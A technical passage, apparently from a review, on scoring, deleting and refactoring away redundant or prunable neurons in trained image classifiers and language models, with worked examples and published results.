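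Weight size is still somewhat informative in trained networks. Of the properties Zhou and colleagues tested, only weight size predicted larger losses both in overall accuracy and in the worst-hit class. Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, got a less favourable result for individual weights, which they call "weight-level neurons". They compared the largest tenth of the weights with the tenth whose removal reduced accuracy the most. The two groups overlapped by at most about 25 percent, compared with the roughly 10 percent expected if the rankings were unrelated. When they removed the largest tenth and retrained the network, accuracy stayed 10 to 20 percent below its starting level, but the lasting damage came from removing a narrow band around the top 0.1 percent.

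In language models, some activations are far larger than the rest. As *Scalpel and Brush* (2026) explains, a small weight can matter a great deal if it multiplies a very large activation. A pruning method called Wanda therefore scores each weight by multiplying its size by the overall size of the activations it multiplies.

Firing frequency is the share of inputs on which a ReLU neuron's activation is above zero:

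fᵢ = (inputs with aᵢ > 0) / (all inputs)

A neuron that fires on one image in 200 gets a very low score even if it is the only one that separates two rare classes, while a neuron that fires on every image gets the highest possible score even if its outgoing weights are zero. The score also works poorly for nonlinearities that rarely output exactly zero, including those in many language models.

Activation times gradient estimates the effect of zero ablation without carrying it out. If L is the network's error, the score is

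sᵢ = |aᵢ × ∂L/∂aᵢ|

where ∂L/∂aᵢ is the rate at which the error changes as the activation changes. One forward and one backward pass per input score every neuron at once. Arora and colleagues' first formula for ranking neurons works the same way, with the difference between two activations in place of aᵢ.

The estimate assumes that the error changes at a constant rate as the neuron's activation falls to zero. Suppose the output is y = 1 − ReLU(1 − a), where a is the neuron's activation and equals 3. Small changes to a leave y at 1, so the gradient and the score are both zero. But setting a to 0 lowers y from 1 to 0.

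A fifth score measures how much each neuron adds to its block's output. It is the average of ‖aⱼwⱼ‖², the squared length of the neuron's activation aⱼ times its column of outgoing weights wⱼ. *Unlocking Structured Pruning for Reasoning Language Models via Attention-Preserving MLP Trimming* (2026) computed this score for Qwen3-14B on the model's own solutions to competition mathematics problems. The top 38.2 percent of MLP neurons accounted for 89.4 percent of the total score. The remaining neurons are not necessarily prunable, because later layers may depend on their small contributions. Large contributions can also cancel each other. For example, if two copies of a neuron have activation 1 and outgoing weights 5 and −4, they score 25 and 16, but their contributions sum to 1.

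### Moving a constant into the next layer's bias

Zero ablation can greatly overstate the importance of a neuron whose activation hardly varies. For example, a neuron might have activations of 9.8, 10.1, 10.1 and 10.0 on four inputs, an outgoing weight of 0.5, and a next-layer bias of 1. Setting the neuron to zero lowers the next layer's sum by about 5 on every input. But its average activation is 10, so an engineer can treat it like a constant neuron, deleting it and raising the bias from 1 to 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 6. The largest error in the sum across the four inputs is then 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1.

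Berisha, Mehnert and Condurache (2025), in *Variance-Based Pruning for Accelerating and Compressing Trained Networks*, turned this into a general method. They record the mean μᵢ and variance σᵢ² of every MLP neuron's activation, delete the neurons with the lowest variance, and move their means into the bias:

b′ = b + Σ wᵢμᵢ

Here the sum runs over the deleted neurons, and wᵢ is the weight from neuron i. Replacing an activation by its mean gives an average squared error of σᵢ², the smallest error any constant can give.

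But variance leaves out the outgoing weight, which multiplies the error just as it does for near-duplicates. The method would delete a neuron with a variance of 0.01 and an outgoing weight of 45 before one with a variance of 1 and an outgoing weight of 0.01. Deleting the first causes an average squared error of 45² × 0.01 = 20.25, while deleting the second causes an error of 0.01² × 1 = 0.0001.

Berisha and colleagues tested the method on DeiT-Base, a transformer that classifies images with 81.7 percent accuracy on the ImageNet dataset. They removed half of its MLP neurons and then fine-tuned it (trained it further) for ten passes through the data.

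| How they chose the neurons | Accuracy after deletion | Accuracy after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest weights | 0.4% | 78.9% |
| SNIP, a gradient-based score | 53.2% | 80.4% |
| Lowest variance, means discarded | 26.0% | 80.6% |
| Lowest variance, means moved into the bias | 66.4% | 81.0% |

Moving the means accounts for 40 points of the accuracy that remains after deletion. Without that step, choosing neurons by variance does worse than SNIP, because a low-variance neuron may have a large mean.

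Fine-tuning nearly erases the differences. Deleting the neurons with the smallest weights left the network almost useless, but fine-tuning brought it back to within three points of its original accuracy. High accuracy after fine-tuning is therefore little evidence that the deleted neurons were prunable, because the remaining weights have changed to make up for the loss.

With only 20 percent of its MLP neurons removed, DeiT-Base was still 80.9 percent accurate before any fine-tuning. This is much better evidence that the network could spare those neurons, apart from their constant contributions. But the accuracy figure doesn't show whether each image kept the same predicted label.

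The variance has to be measured after the nonlinearity. DeiT's nonlinearity, GELU, maps negative inputs to values between about −0.2 and 0, so a neuron's output can be nearly constant even when its weighted sum varies widely. When Berisha and colleagues pruned using variance measured before the nonlinearity, accuracy fell to 0.4 percent.

### Why the scores do not add up

A score for one neuron describes what happens when all the others are still there. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, give an extreme example of how misleading this can be. They added noise to a language model's input, ranked its units by how much their activations changed, and set the top units to zero one after another. They tracked perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, where lower is better. In a version of Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters, four units were enough to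 destroy the model:

| Units set to zero | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9 |
| Any one of the four | 18.1 to 18.5 |
| Any two | 19.0 to 19.7 |
| Any three | 22.7 to 24.9 |
| All four | about 1.6 million |

Adding the four separate increases would predict a perplexity of 19.6. Rankings by activation size or gradient size did not find such units in three models of around 70 billion parameters. Perplexity rose only modestly even after Qin and colleagues removed 1,000 units chosen by either ranking.

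Most of these critical units are entries in the MLP block's output, after the shrinking matrix, rather than MLP neurons in the sense used so far. Each one combines contributions from every neuron in the block. Zeroing units inside the block did much less harm. Zeroing the ten highest-ranked raised perplexity to 74, and zeroing the top 1,000 raised it to 307. Some of the damage may also come from using zero as the replacement value.

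Greedy removal accounts for interactions between components by testing each deletion on the network left by earlier deletions. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) describes the procedure for any kind of component, including neurons. It starts with the full network and goes through the components in order, deleting each one if the network still passes a chosen test without it. One pass through n components takes n tests. A later deletion can make a component that was kept earlier removable, so a more thorough version repeats the pass until no single deletion succeeds, which can take on the order of n² tests.

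Even then, the result may be far from the smallest possible network. Hadad and colleagues use components that each output 0 or 1, and the final output is 1 when an odd number of them output 1. Suppose the remaining components output x₂, x₁ and x₁. The two copies of x₁ cancel, so the final output is x₂, which is correct. Deleting any one component makes the output wrong for some inputs, so the greedy procedure stops with three components, even though deleting both copies of x₁ would leave one component and the right output.

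The order of deletion matters too. In the same example, the full network has another component that outputs 1 when x₁ and x₂ differ, and combining it with a single copy of x₁ also produces x₂. A search that ends with these two components can't remove either one, although the component that outputs x₂ would be enough by itself.

A similar remedy for score-based pruning is to delete a few neurons, recompute every score, and repeat. Recomputing the scores accounts for some interactions between neurons, but the cancelling pairs that Reed and Marks describe can still score highly in every round.

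### Deleting neurons from recent models

Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, deleted MLP neurons from four Qwen2.5 models, two specialised for mathematics and two for programming. They ran 800 prompts from the model's own task, along with 800 reading-comprehension questions and 800 everyday conversations. Each neuron's score compares its average activation size on the two kinds of prompt:

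S = (μ_target − μ_other) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation over all the prompts. They deleted the lowest-scoring neurons, taking the same share from every layer. The table gives the percentage of school mathematics problems or programming tasks that each model then solved.

| Model | Intact | 5% deleted | 10% deleted | 20% deleted | 35% deleted | 35%, then fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
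| Mathematics, 7B | 94.5 | 93.3 | 92.2 | 85.7 | 57.9 | 73.8 |
| Mathematics, 1.5B | 84.0 | 82.5 | 82.1 | 68.9 | 22.4 | 51.3 |
| Programming, 7B | 85.4 | 81.7 | 79.3 | 65.9 | 43.3 | 68.3 |
| Programming, 1.5B | 62.8 | 47.6 | 45.1 | 32.9 | 6.7 | 31.1 |

Siam and colleagues conclude that performance drops sharply once 15 to 20 percent of the neurons are deleted. This fits the smaller mathematics model well. The larger one has its steepest drop later, from 82.9 to 68.7 percent, when deletion increases from 25 to 30 percent of neurons. The smaller programming model loses 15 points at the first deletion step, so it has little room for deletion. The programming scores come from a single run on 164 tasks.

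Deleting neurons from the other end of the ranking did far more damage. The models nearly failed when they lost the 5 percent of neurons most specific to their task, and solved nothing after losing about 10 percent. Their performance on reading comprehension and conversation stayed relatively stable, so the damage was not general.

Deleting the low-scoring neurons did the most harm to those other tasks. Many of these neurons are therefore prunable only if the data consist of mathematics or code. Pruning by this score can also remove neurons that the target task needs. Siam and colleagues point out that a neuron with average activations of 0.5 on mathematics and 0.8 elsewhere can get the same score as one with 0.1 and 0.4, even though the first is five times as active on mathematics.

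Wang (2026), in *Spectral structural distortion reveals redundant neurons in neural networks*, scores a neuron by how much its relationships with other neurons change when the layer applies its nonlinearity. The method links neurons that respond similarly across inputs, once using their values before the nonlinearity and once using their values after it. Let pᵢⱼ and qᵢⱼ be the strengths of the links before and after. The method then looks for ways to assign a number xᵢ to each neuron that make this ratio as large as possible:

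R = Σ pᵢⱼ(xᵢ − xⱼ)² / Σ qᵢⱼ(xᵢ − xⱼ)²

A large R means neurons with strong links before the nonlinearity get very different numbers, while those with strong links after it get similar ones. A neuron scores highly if its numbers differ greatly from those of its original neighbours. Wang deletes low-scoring neurons in rounds and recomputes the scores each time. The score doesn't depend on outgoing weights, so a neuron could rank as important even if all its outgoing weights were zero.

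Wang measured the effect of removing units before retraining in LeNet-5, a small network that classifies handwritten digits. Removing small groups of high-scoring units lowered accuracy by 0.719 percentage points more than removing low-scoring ones. The difference is statistically clear, but it doesn't show how many neurons the network could lose.

The larger reductions all included retraining. Several small networks lost about half their parameters and became slightly more accurate. Some of that gain may come from the extra training, since most of the original networks had been trained for only one pass through their data. BERT, an older language model, lost 40 percent of its MLP neurons and attention heads. Its accuracy on a question-answering task rose from 77.1 to 77.9 percent, but its score for judging whether sentences are grammatical fell from 0.559 to 0.396. TinyLlama lost about 61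 percent of the units eligible for deletion, and its accuracy at classifying the sentiment of sentences fell from 93.0 to 87.7 percent. These results are evidence that the models could be compressed, but not that the deleted units were prunable, because retraining gave the models a chance to adapt.

### The test data and the tolerance

Casper and colleagues' tolerance of 20 percent is generous, though they found similar trends at tolerances of up to 50 percent. On a test set with ten equally common classes, a network could mislabel every cat and dog and stay within the 20 percent limit. The neurons it needs to recognise cats and dogs would then count as prunable.

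A rare kind of input may also be missing from the test set by chance. If it occurs once in 100,000 inputs, a random test set of 10,000 has about a 90 percent chance of containing none. A neuron that matters only for such inputs would then be judged prunable, even by a test that allowed no labels to change.

Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, studied which images pruning affects. They removed individual weights during training, so their results apply only indirectly to deleting neurons from a finished network. For each level of pruning, they trained 30 copies of ResNet-50, an image classifier, on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Removing 90 percent of the weights lowered average accuracy only from 76.7 to 72.6 percent, but 637 classes gained or lost significantly more accuracy than the average.

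Removing 30 percent of the weights lowered accuracy by 0.2 points, and 68 classes showed a significant change. This is weaker evidence of hidden damage than it may seem, because about 50 classes in 1,000 would show a significant change by chance at the significance level Hooker and colleagues used.

They also picked out images whose most common label differed between the pruned and unpruned networks. At 90 percent pruning, this was about a tenth of the test images, and even unpruned networks classified only 40 percent of them correctly. When 85 people examined a sample, they judged that 44 percent required a fine distinction, such as between two kinds of crab, and that 20 percent had a wrong or inadequate label. Each figure was 9 percent for other images. Some of the changed answers are therefore not real losses, but pruning does seem to mostly harm performance on unusual or difficult images,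 which have little effect on average accuracy.

For language models, whether neurons seem prunable can also depend on whether the test asks for written or multiple-choice answers. *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) describes pruned models that can pick the right answer from a list but no longer write it. Asked when the Azores were discovered, one model wrote "Around 1427" before pruning and "the 15th century" afterward, which is vaguer but not wrong. After pruning, the first token of the original answer was still the model's third most likely token, and the model still picked the correct option in a multiple-choice version.

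The opposite happened in Siam and colleagues' larger mathematics model. With 35 percent of its MLP neurons deleted, it still solved 57.9 percent of the problems, but in nearly every case it kept repeating itself instead of stopping. This would not show up if only the final answers were checked, but comparing the whole outputs would show that almost every response had changed.

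## How are redundant neurons found and refactored away?

Deletion tests can miss redundant neurons, so researchers look for them by comparing neurons' activations within a layer. They record the layer's activations on a dataset, estimate how many neurons are needed to reproduce them, and choose which to keep. They then change the next layer's weights so that the kept neurons replace the contributions of the removed ones.

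### The activation matrix and its rank

The recorded activations form the activation matrix, A. Here is a small one:

| Input | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Neuron 3's activation is always the sum of the other two, and neurons 1 and 2 are not multiples of each other. A therefore has two linearly independent columns, which means its rank is 2, so one neuron is redundant.

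Comparing the neurons in pairs would understate this redundancy. Neurons 1 and 2 are uncorrelated, and each has a correlation of about 0.71 with neuron 3. The squared correlation is the share of one neuron's variance that the other explains, so neurons 1 and 2 each explain half of neuron 3's variance and together explain all of it. The understatement grows with the number of neurons involved. If a neuron is the sum of 25 uncorrelated neurons with equal variance, its correlation with each is only 0.2.

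The exact rank has the opposite problem, because the slightest deviation counts as independence. If neuron 3's last activation were 2.3 instead of 2, the rank would be 3 and no neuron would count as redundant. Mariet and Sra (2015), in *Diversity Networks*, point out that a training set usually has far more inputs than a layer has neurons, so the columns are probably linearly independent. Keeping the largest independent set may then mean keeping every neuron.

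### Counting with principal components

Casper and colleagues avoid this problem with principal component analysis (PCA), which measures how much of a layer's variation a smaller number of quantities can capture. PCA subtracts each neuron's average and then finds the first principal component, which is the weighted combination of neurons that varies most across the inputs when the squared weights must add up to 1. Each later component is the combination that varies most among those at right angles to all the earlier ones.

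Let λ₁, λ₂, …, λₙ be the variances of the n components, from largest to smallest. Casper and colleagues find the smallest k for which

(λ₁ + … + λₖ) / (λ₁ + … + λₙ) ≥ 0.95

and count the other n − k neurons as redundant. They found similar trends when they raised the share of variance left unexplained from 5 percent to as much as 15 percent.

In the example, the first component, (a₁ + a₂ + 2a₃)/√6, accounts for 75 percent of the variance. The second, (a₁ − a₂)/√2, accounts for the other 25 percent, and the third accounts for none. Two components are enough, so one of the three neurons is redundant. Changing neuron 3's last activation to 2.3 gives the third component about 0.1 percent of the variance, so two components are still enough.

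In convolutional layers, Casper and colleagues treat each feature map as one neuron and each position in it as a separate example, sampling up to 50,000 positions per filter. They reason that two positions in a map differ only in which part of the image they respond to, so shifting the image can give one the activity of the other. This approach also keeps the computation manageable. But they counted prunable units by position, so for these layers a researcher can't add the prunable and redundant counts or compare them directly.

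PCA can also count a neuron as redundant just because its activation varies little. Suppose two neurons are uncorrelated, one with a variance of 99 and the other with a variance of 1. The first component is the high-variance neuron, which accounts for 99 percent of the total variance. The low-variance neuron then counts as redundant, although no other neuron carries its information. If its outgoing weights are large, removing it could change the output considerably.

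### Rewriting the next layer's weights

Let W be the matrix of outgoing weights, with one row for each neuron in the layer and one column for each neuron in the next. The product AW then gives the weighted sums that reach the next layer on every input, before it adds its biases. Refactoring keeps some of the columns of A, which form a smaller matrix A′, and looks for new weights W′ such that

A′W′ ≈ AW

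Least squares chooses the W′ that makes the sum of the squared differences as small as possible. If the columns of A′ are linearly independent, the answer is

W′ = (A′ᵀA′)⁻¹A′ᵀAW

where ᵀ means swapping a matrix's rows and columns.

In the version of the example where neuron 3's last activation is 2.3, least squares gives a₃ ≈ 1.1a₁ + 1.1a₂. If the outgoing weights of the three neurons are 2, 1 and 3, removing neuron 3 means adding 3 × 1.1 = 3.3 to each of the other two weights, which become 5.3 and 4.3.

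| Input | Original sum | Neuron 3 deleted | Neuron 3 refactored away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 4.3 |
| 3 | 5 | 2 | 5.3 |
| 4 | 9.9 | 3 | 9.6 |

Deleting the neuron changes the sum by as much as 6.9. Refactoring changes it by at most 0.3, which is the mismatch in activation (0.1) multiplied by the outgoing weight (3).

The calculation needs inputs but no labels, and it does not change the kept neurons' incoming weights, so it gives better evidence of redundancy than fine-tuning does.

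### From a count to a list of neurons

Like the rank, PCA doesn't identify which neurons are surplus, because each component is usually a mixture of many neurons. An engineer can't keep a component while deleting the neurons it is made of.

The count can also overstate how many neurons can be removed. Any k neurons capture at most as much variance as the first k components, so n − k is an upper limit on the number that can be removed at the same tolerance. Suppose each of 100 neurons carries the same signal, with a variance of 1, plus independent noise with a variance of 0.05. The first component is close to an average of all 100 neurons, which cancels most of the noise, and it captures 95.3 percent of the variance. PCA therefore counts 99 neurons as redundant. But any single neuron includes its own noise, so predicting the other 99 from it leaves 9.2 percent of the variance unexplained.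 Getting below 5 percent takes eight neurons, so only 92 can be removed.

Chee, Damle and colleagues (2021) explain in *Model Preserving Compression for Neural Networks* that the neurons cannot be replaced with the components themselves, because the nonlinearity leaves no clear way to turn a mixture of activations back into a neuron's incoming weights. In the three-neuron example, the component (a₁ − a₂)/√2 is negative on input 2, and no ReLU neuron can output a negative number. Some compression methods put the mixtures in an extra layer instead, but this changes the network's structure.

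Chee and colleagues use an interpolative decomposition, which approximates a matrix using a subset of its own columns:

A ≈ A′T

The columns of A′ are the activations of real neurons, and T says how to combine them to reproduce every neuron in the layer. The new outgoing weights are then W′ = TW. Finding the best subset is hard, so they use a method that Businger and Golub published in 1965:

1. Choose the column with the greatest length, meaning the square root of the sum of its squared entries.
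2. Subtract from every other column the part that the chosen column can reproduce.
3. Choose the longest of the remainders and repeat, stopping when all the remainders are small.
4. Write each column left over as a weighted sum of the chosen ones.

In the original example, where neuron 3 is exactly the sum of the others, it has the longest column and so comes first. Subtracting half of it from neuron 1 leaves (0, −0.5, 0.5, 0), and doing the same to neuron 2 leaves (0, 0.5, −0.5, 0). These are equally long, so the method can take either. If it takes neuron 1, nothing remains of neuron 2, and a₂ = a₃ − a₁. With outgoing weights of 2, 1 and 3, the next layer receives

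2a₁ + (a₃ − a₁) + 3a₃ = a₁ + 4a₃

The method removes neuron 2 here, though removing either of the others would be just as exact.

This procedure doesn't look at the outgoing weights when it chooses neurons. Chee and colleagues prove that, for a network with one hidden layer and one output, the average squared change in the output on the dataset is at most

ε²‖u‖²‖A‖²/n

where ε is the relative error of the decomposition, u the list of outgoing weights and n the number of inputs. The limit grows with the square of the outgoing weights. It is therefore of little use for near-duplicates like those that Martinelli and colleagues found.

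El Halabi, Srinivas and Lacoste-Julien (2022), in *Data-Efficient Structured Pruning via Submodular Optimization*, take the outgoing weights into account by choosing the neurons and the new weights together. Their method looks for the k neurons that best reproduce the next layer's input, AW, instead of A. In the original example, AW is (0, 4, 5, 9), and neuron 3 alone, with a weight of 4.5, gives (0, 4.5, 4.5, 9). One neuron is nearly enough, even though A has rank 2, because the next layer uses only one combination of the activations.

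Finding the best set of neurons to keep is NP-hard, so El Halabi and colleagues start with none and repeatedly add the one that reduces the error most, refitting the weights each time. They prove that this achieves at least a fraction 1 − e^(−γ) of the largest possible reduction. If adding a group of neurons never reduces the error by more than the sum of its members' separate reductions, γ is 1 and the fraction is 63 percent. But their proven lower bound on γ falls to zero as small groups of neurons approach linear dependence, so the guarantee is weakest in very redundant layers, though the procedure may still work well there.

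### Whether the smaller network gives the same answers

Chee and colleagues measured how often a compressed network gives the same label as the original. Casper and colleagues use the same standard to define frivolous neurons. Chee's team halved the arithmetic in VGG-16, a convolutional classifier, on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes.

| Network | Accuracy | Same label as the original | Passes of fine-tuning |
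|---|---|---|---|
| Interpolative decomposition | 93.3% | 97.3% | 60 |
| Deletion of channels with small weights | 93.6% | 93.2% | 200 |
| Full-size network trained separately | 93.6% | 93.0% | none |

The network pruned of its small-weight channels is slightly more accurate than the refactored one, but it agrees with the original hardly more often than an unrelated network does, so it kept the original's accuracy but not its function. Its longer fine-tuning may explain some of the difference in agreement, since Chee and colleagues note that fine-tuning tends to reduce agreement. The refactored network's 97.3 percent agreement was also measured after some fine-tuning. When Chee and colleagues combined their method with a second compression technique and didn't fine-tune the whole network, agreement was 95.9 percent.

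Removing about 29 percent of the neurons in every layer halves a network's arithmetic, because the arithmetic in each layer is proportional to its width multiplied by the previous layer's.

Their method removed much more from a network that predicts how strongly small molecules bind to proteins, cutting 95 percent of its arithmetic without fine-tuning and without a significant change in accuracy. If every layer had shrunk equally, the network would have lost more than three quarters of its channels. This shows that some trained networks contain a lot that can be removed, but one oversized network is weak evidence of how common this is.

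Refactoring also depends on the data used to fit the new weights. Chee and colleagues left one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes out of that data and halved VGG-16's arithmetic without fine-tuning. Accuracy on the missing class fell by only a few percentage points. Deleting the channels with the smallest weights instead destroyed almost all accuracy on that class, and fine-tuning on the other nine classes restored none of it. The relationships between the neurons therefore held reasonably well on an unfamiliar kind of image, though the researchers' theory covers only new data from the same source.

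### Earlier fusing and merging methods

Mariet and Sra had used least squares in the same way in 2015, calling it "fusing". They chose the neurons to keep by drawing a random set that favours variety. The similarity between two neurons was

exp(−β‖vᵢ − vⱼ‖²)

where vᵢ and vⱼ are their columns of activations and β is a constant. The probability of a set was proportional to the determinant of its table of similarities. For a pair with similarity s, the determinant is about 1 − s², so a pair with a similarity of 0.1 is about five times as likely to stay as a pair with a similarity of 0.9.

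The method favours neurons that differ from one another, but it compares only two at a time. A neuron equal to the sum of two others may differ greatly from both, so the method could keep all three.

El Halabi and colleagues conclude that most of the method's advantage came from the new weights rather than the choice of neurons. In networks that classify handwritten digits, fusing considerably reduced the errors from deletion even when 90 percent of a layer's neurons were gone, and it greatly helped networks that had lost neurons at random. This is expected in a very redundant layer, where many different sets of neurons can reproduce the rest.

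Kim, Kim and colleagues (2020) use no data in *Neuron Merging*. They first choose neurons to delete by a standard score, such as weight size. For each deleted neuron, they find the kept neuron whose incoming weights point in the most similar direction and measure the ratio of the two weight vectors' lengths. They then multiply the deleted neuron's outgoing weights by that ratio and add them to the kept neuron's.

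Suppose a deleted ReLU neuron has incoming weights of 2 and 4, and a kept one has weights of 1 and 2. If neither has a bias, the deleted neuron's activation is always twice the kept neuron's, so the merge is exact if the deleted neuron's outgoing weights are doubled and added to the kept neuron's. Kim and colleagues prove that, within their scheme, a merge is exact for every input only when the deleted neuron is a positive multiple of a single kept neuron. Combining several kept neurons fails in general because ReLU doesn't preserve sums. For example, ReLU(−1 + 0.5) is 0, but ReLU(−1) + ReLU(0.5) is 0.5.

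They tested the method without fine-tuning. In VGG-16, they removed half the filters from seven layers, which cut the number of parameters by 64 percent:

| Dataset | Original accuracy | After deletion | After merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.7% | 88.7% | 93.2% |
| CIFAR-100, with fewer layers thinned | 73.3% | 67.7% | 71.6% |

The nearly complete recovery on CIFAR-10 doesn't show that the deleted filters were copies of others. In convolutional networks, Kim and colleagues merged filters whenever the cosine of the angle between their weights was at least 0.1, where 1 means the same direction, so some of the merged filters may have been quite different. Deletion also reduces the scale of the next layer's input, while merging keeps it roughly unchanged, and this difference may account for part of the gain.

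### Deletion compared with folding

Folding groups neurons with similar incoming weights and replaces each group with a single neuron. *Cut Less, Fold More* (Saukh, Wang and colleagues, ICLR 2026) compares folding with pruning using the geometry of the weights. Each neuron's incoming weights form one row of a matrix. Pruning a neuron sets its row to zero, while folding replaces every row in a cluster with the cluster's mean. The neurons in the cluster are then identical, so an engineer can keep one of them and give it the sum of their outgoing weights.

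Pruning and folding are both orthogonal projections, which means that each moves the matrix to the nearest one with a certain property: zeros in the chosen rows for pruning, and equal rows within each cluster for folding.

Now take any set of r pruned rows w₁, …, wᵣ and put them into one cluster instead. If μ is their mean, the squared distance from the original weights is

Σ‖wᵢ − μ‖² = Σ‖wᵢ‖² − r‖μ‖²

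The first term on the right is the squared distance that pruning moves the weights. The second is never negative, so folding the rows into their mean never moves the weights further than setting them to zero. Suppose the pruned rows are (3, 1) and (1, 3). Setting both to zero gives a squared distance of 10 + 10 = 20. Replacing both with their mean, (2, 2), gives 2 + 2 = 4. If the rows were (3, 1) and (−3, −1), their mean would be zero, so both methods would move the weights equally far.

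The folded network in this proof has one more neuron than the pruned network, because folding keeps a neuron for the cluster's mean. With equal numbers of neurons, pruning can stay closer to the original weights. For example, if three neurons have incoming weights (10, 0), (0, 10) and (0, 0), pruning the last leaves the weights unchanged, while the closest fold to two neurons is at a squared distance of 50. In the networks they examined, Saukh and colleagues found that one extra neuron made very little difference. In nearly every layer, switching from pruning to folding at the same size reduced the distance by ten to a hundred times as much as the extra neuron did.

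A smaller distance in the weights doesn't guarantee a smaller change in what the network computes. Saukh and colleagues assume that the network's error changes by at most a constant κ times the distance. If κ is large, both methods could raise the error substantially within that limit, and the one that moves the weights less could raise it more. The distance also leaves out the outgoing weights, so it is small for folding near-duplicate neurons even when folding them would noticeably change the output.

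Saukh and colleagues compared folding with pruning on more than 1,000 trained image classifiers, including 792 ResNet18 networks trained with different settings. Both methods removed the same number of neurons, and pruning deleted those with the smallest weights. The folded classifiers were usually more accurate, especially when the methods removed a moderate or large share of each layer, and they remained more accurate after one to five passes of fine-tuning.

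Folding's advantage over pruning shrank or reversed in ResNet18 networks trained at very high learning rates with Adam, a common training algorithm. Saukh and colleagues relate this to sharpness, which is how much a network's error rises when its weights change slightly. When they removed 40 percent of each layer from the ResNet18 networks trained with Adam, the difference in sharpness between the folded and pruned versions had a correlation of −0.93 with the difference in accuracy. Folding's accuracy advantage tended to be larger where it left the network less sharp than pruning did. Both differences are effects of compression, so the correlation doesn't establish that sharpness caused the loss of accuracy.

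### The language-model results

Saukh and colleagues also trained 36 small Llama-style language models, 18 with 60 million parameters and 18 with 130 million, and compressed only their MLP blocks. The table shows perplexity before and after they removed half of the MLP neurons, for five of the training settings. Warm-up is the number of steps over which the learning rate rises to its peak.

| Parameters | Peak learning rate | Warm-up steps | Intact | Pruned | Folded |
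|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 0.001 | 1,100 | 32.14 | 220.54 | 172.57 |
| 60 million | 0.001 | 2,200 | 32.20 | 174.58 | 216.36 |
| 60 million | 0.005 | 2,200 | 29.60 | 360.52 | 208.02 |
| 130 million | 0.001 | 1,100 | 23.90 | 236.16 | 308.77 |
| 130 million | 0.005 | 3,300 | 22.66 | 589.33 | 222.21 |

The first two models differ only in their warm-up and were about equally good before compression, but folding did better on only one of them. Each setting has only one model, so chance may explain some of these reversals. Folding did better on 15 of the 18 smaller models.

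The pattern is clearer in the larger models. Folding did worse in all six that Saukh and colleagues trained at the lowest learning rate and better in all twelve trained at higher rates. Some of those twelve results mean little because the models had trained badly, with perplexities of 54 to 301 before compression. But folding also did much better in the best of the larger models. In the classifiers trained with Adam, however, the highest learning rates hurt folding, so the learning rate alone doesn't predict which method will do better.

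None of the compressed models in the table comes close to its original perplexity. Removing even 20 percent of the MLP neurons raised the first model's perplexity from 32 to 50 with pruning and to 47 with folding. Although these results show which method does less damage, they don't show that a fifth of the neurons, let alone half, were frivolous.

Saukh and colleagues compared folding mainly with deleting neurons by weight size, which is a weak baseline. They didn't test it against methods that use activations to choose which neurons to delete or to refit the next layer, and they left larger language models to future work.

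### Similar weights and dependent activations

Folding detects neurons with similar weights, while the rank of the activation matrix depends on whether some neurons' activations are weighted sums of others'. Either condition can hold without the other.

Suppose three ReLU neurons without biases receive two inputs from an earlier ReLU layer, so the inputs are never negative. Their incoming weights are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The third neuron's activation is always the sum of the other two, so refactoring can remove it without error. But no two weight rows are close, so folding introduces error. Folding one of the closest pairs, the first and third neurons, produces a single neuron with weights (1, 0.5). On the input (0, 2), the original two neurons have activations of 0 and 2, while the merged neuron gives 1 in place of both.

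Suppose two neurons have almost identical incoming weights, (1, 0.01) and (1, −0.01). On the input (3, 100), their activations are 4 and 2. Merging neurons like these could matter a great deal in language models, where a few activations are far larger than the rest.

In *Neuron merging via inverse-activation regression for post-training compression of sigmoid neural networks*, Kuniya and Ohkubo (2026) merged neurons in networks that use the sigmoid nonlinearity, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. To test weights and activations separately at each step, they first grouped neurons either by their weights or by their activations on 10,000 images. They then built a replacement for each group, either by averaging the weights or by fitting the replacement to the group's activations.

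The fitting works because the sigmoid can be reversed. If two neurons have activations of 0.8 and 0.6 on some image and equal influence on the next layer, the replacement should output 0.7, which requires a weighted sum of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Repeating this for every image gives the target sums, and least squares finds the incoming weights and bias that come closest to producing them. This method fails for ReLU because ReLU maps every negative sum to zero.

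On handwritten digits, the most accurate combination grouped neurons by their weights and built the replacements from their activations. The pattern was similar but less clear on images of clothing, where simply averaging the weights did well at moderate compression. Fitting the replacements to random noise instead of real images also helped, but grouping neurons by their responses to noise made results worse.

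This test was too narrow to show that weights are generally better than activations for finding redundancy. When Kuniya and Ohkubo grouped neurons by weights, they included outgoing weights, so a pair with outgoing weights of 5 and −4 would count as less similar than under a method that uses only incoming weights. When they grouped by activations, they looked for neurons that respond alike, so they would have missed a neuron whose activation is the sum of several others. They didn't compare either method with least-squares refactoring or an interpolative decomposition.

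*Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (Plate, Ganzer and colleagues, 2026) uses a coarser kind of similarity, merging ReLU neurons that tend to be on and off for the same inputs. Two such neurons can still have very different activations when both are on, so the method has to compensate for the error that merging introduces. It is meant to speed up optimisation software that has networks built into it. In a chemical-engineering problem, it cut computing time by 40 to 50 percent and gave solutions within 1 percent of the reference.

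## How many frivolous neurons do networks develop, and what produces them?

There is no typical figure for the share of a network's neurons that are frivolous. Published counts for language models range from about 1 percent to 92 percent, mostly because researchers have counted different things, though how a network was trained also makes a large difference. When Casper and colleagues introduced the term "frivolous neurons", they found in their experiments that doubling a network's width usually more than doubled the number of prunable or redundant neurons.

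### Widening image classifiers

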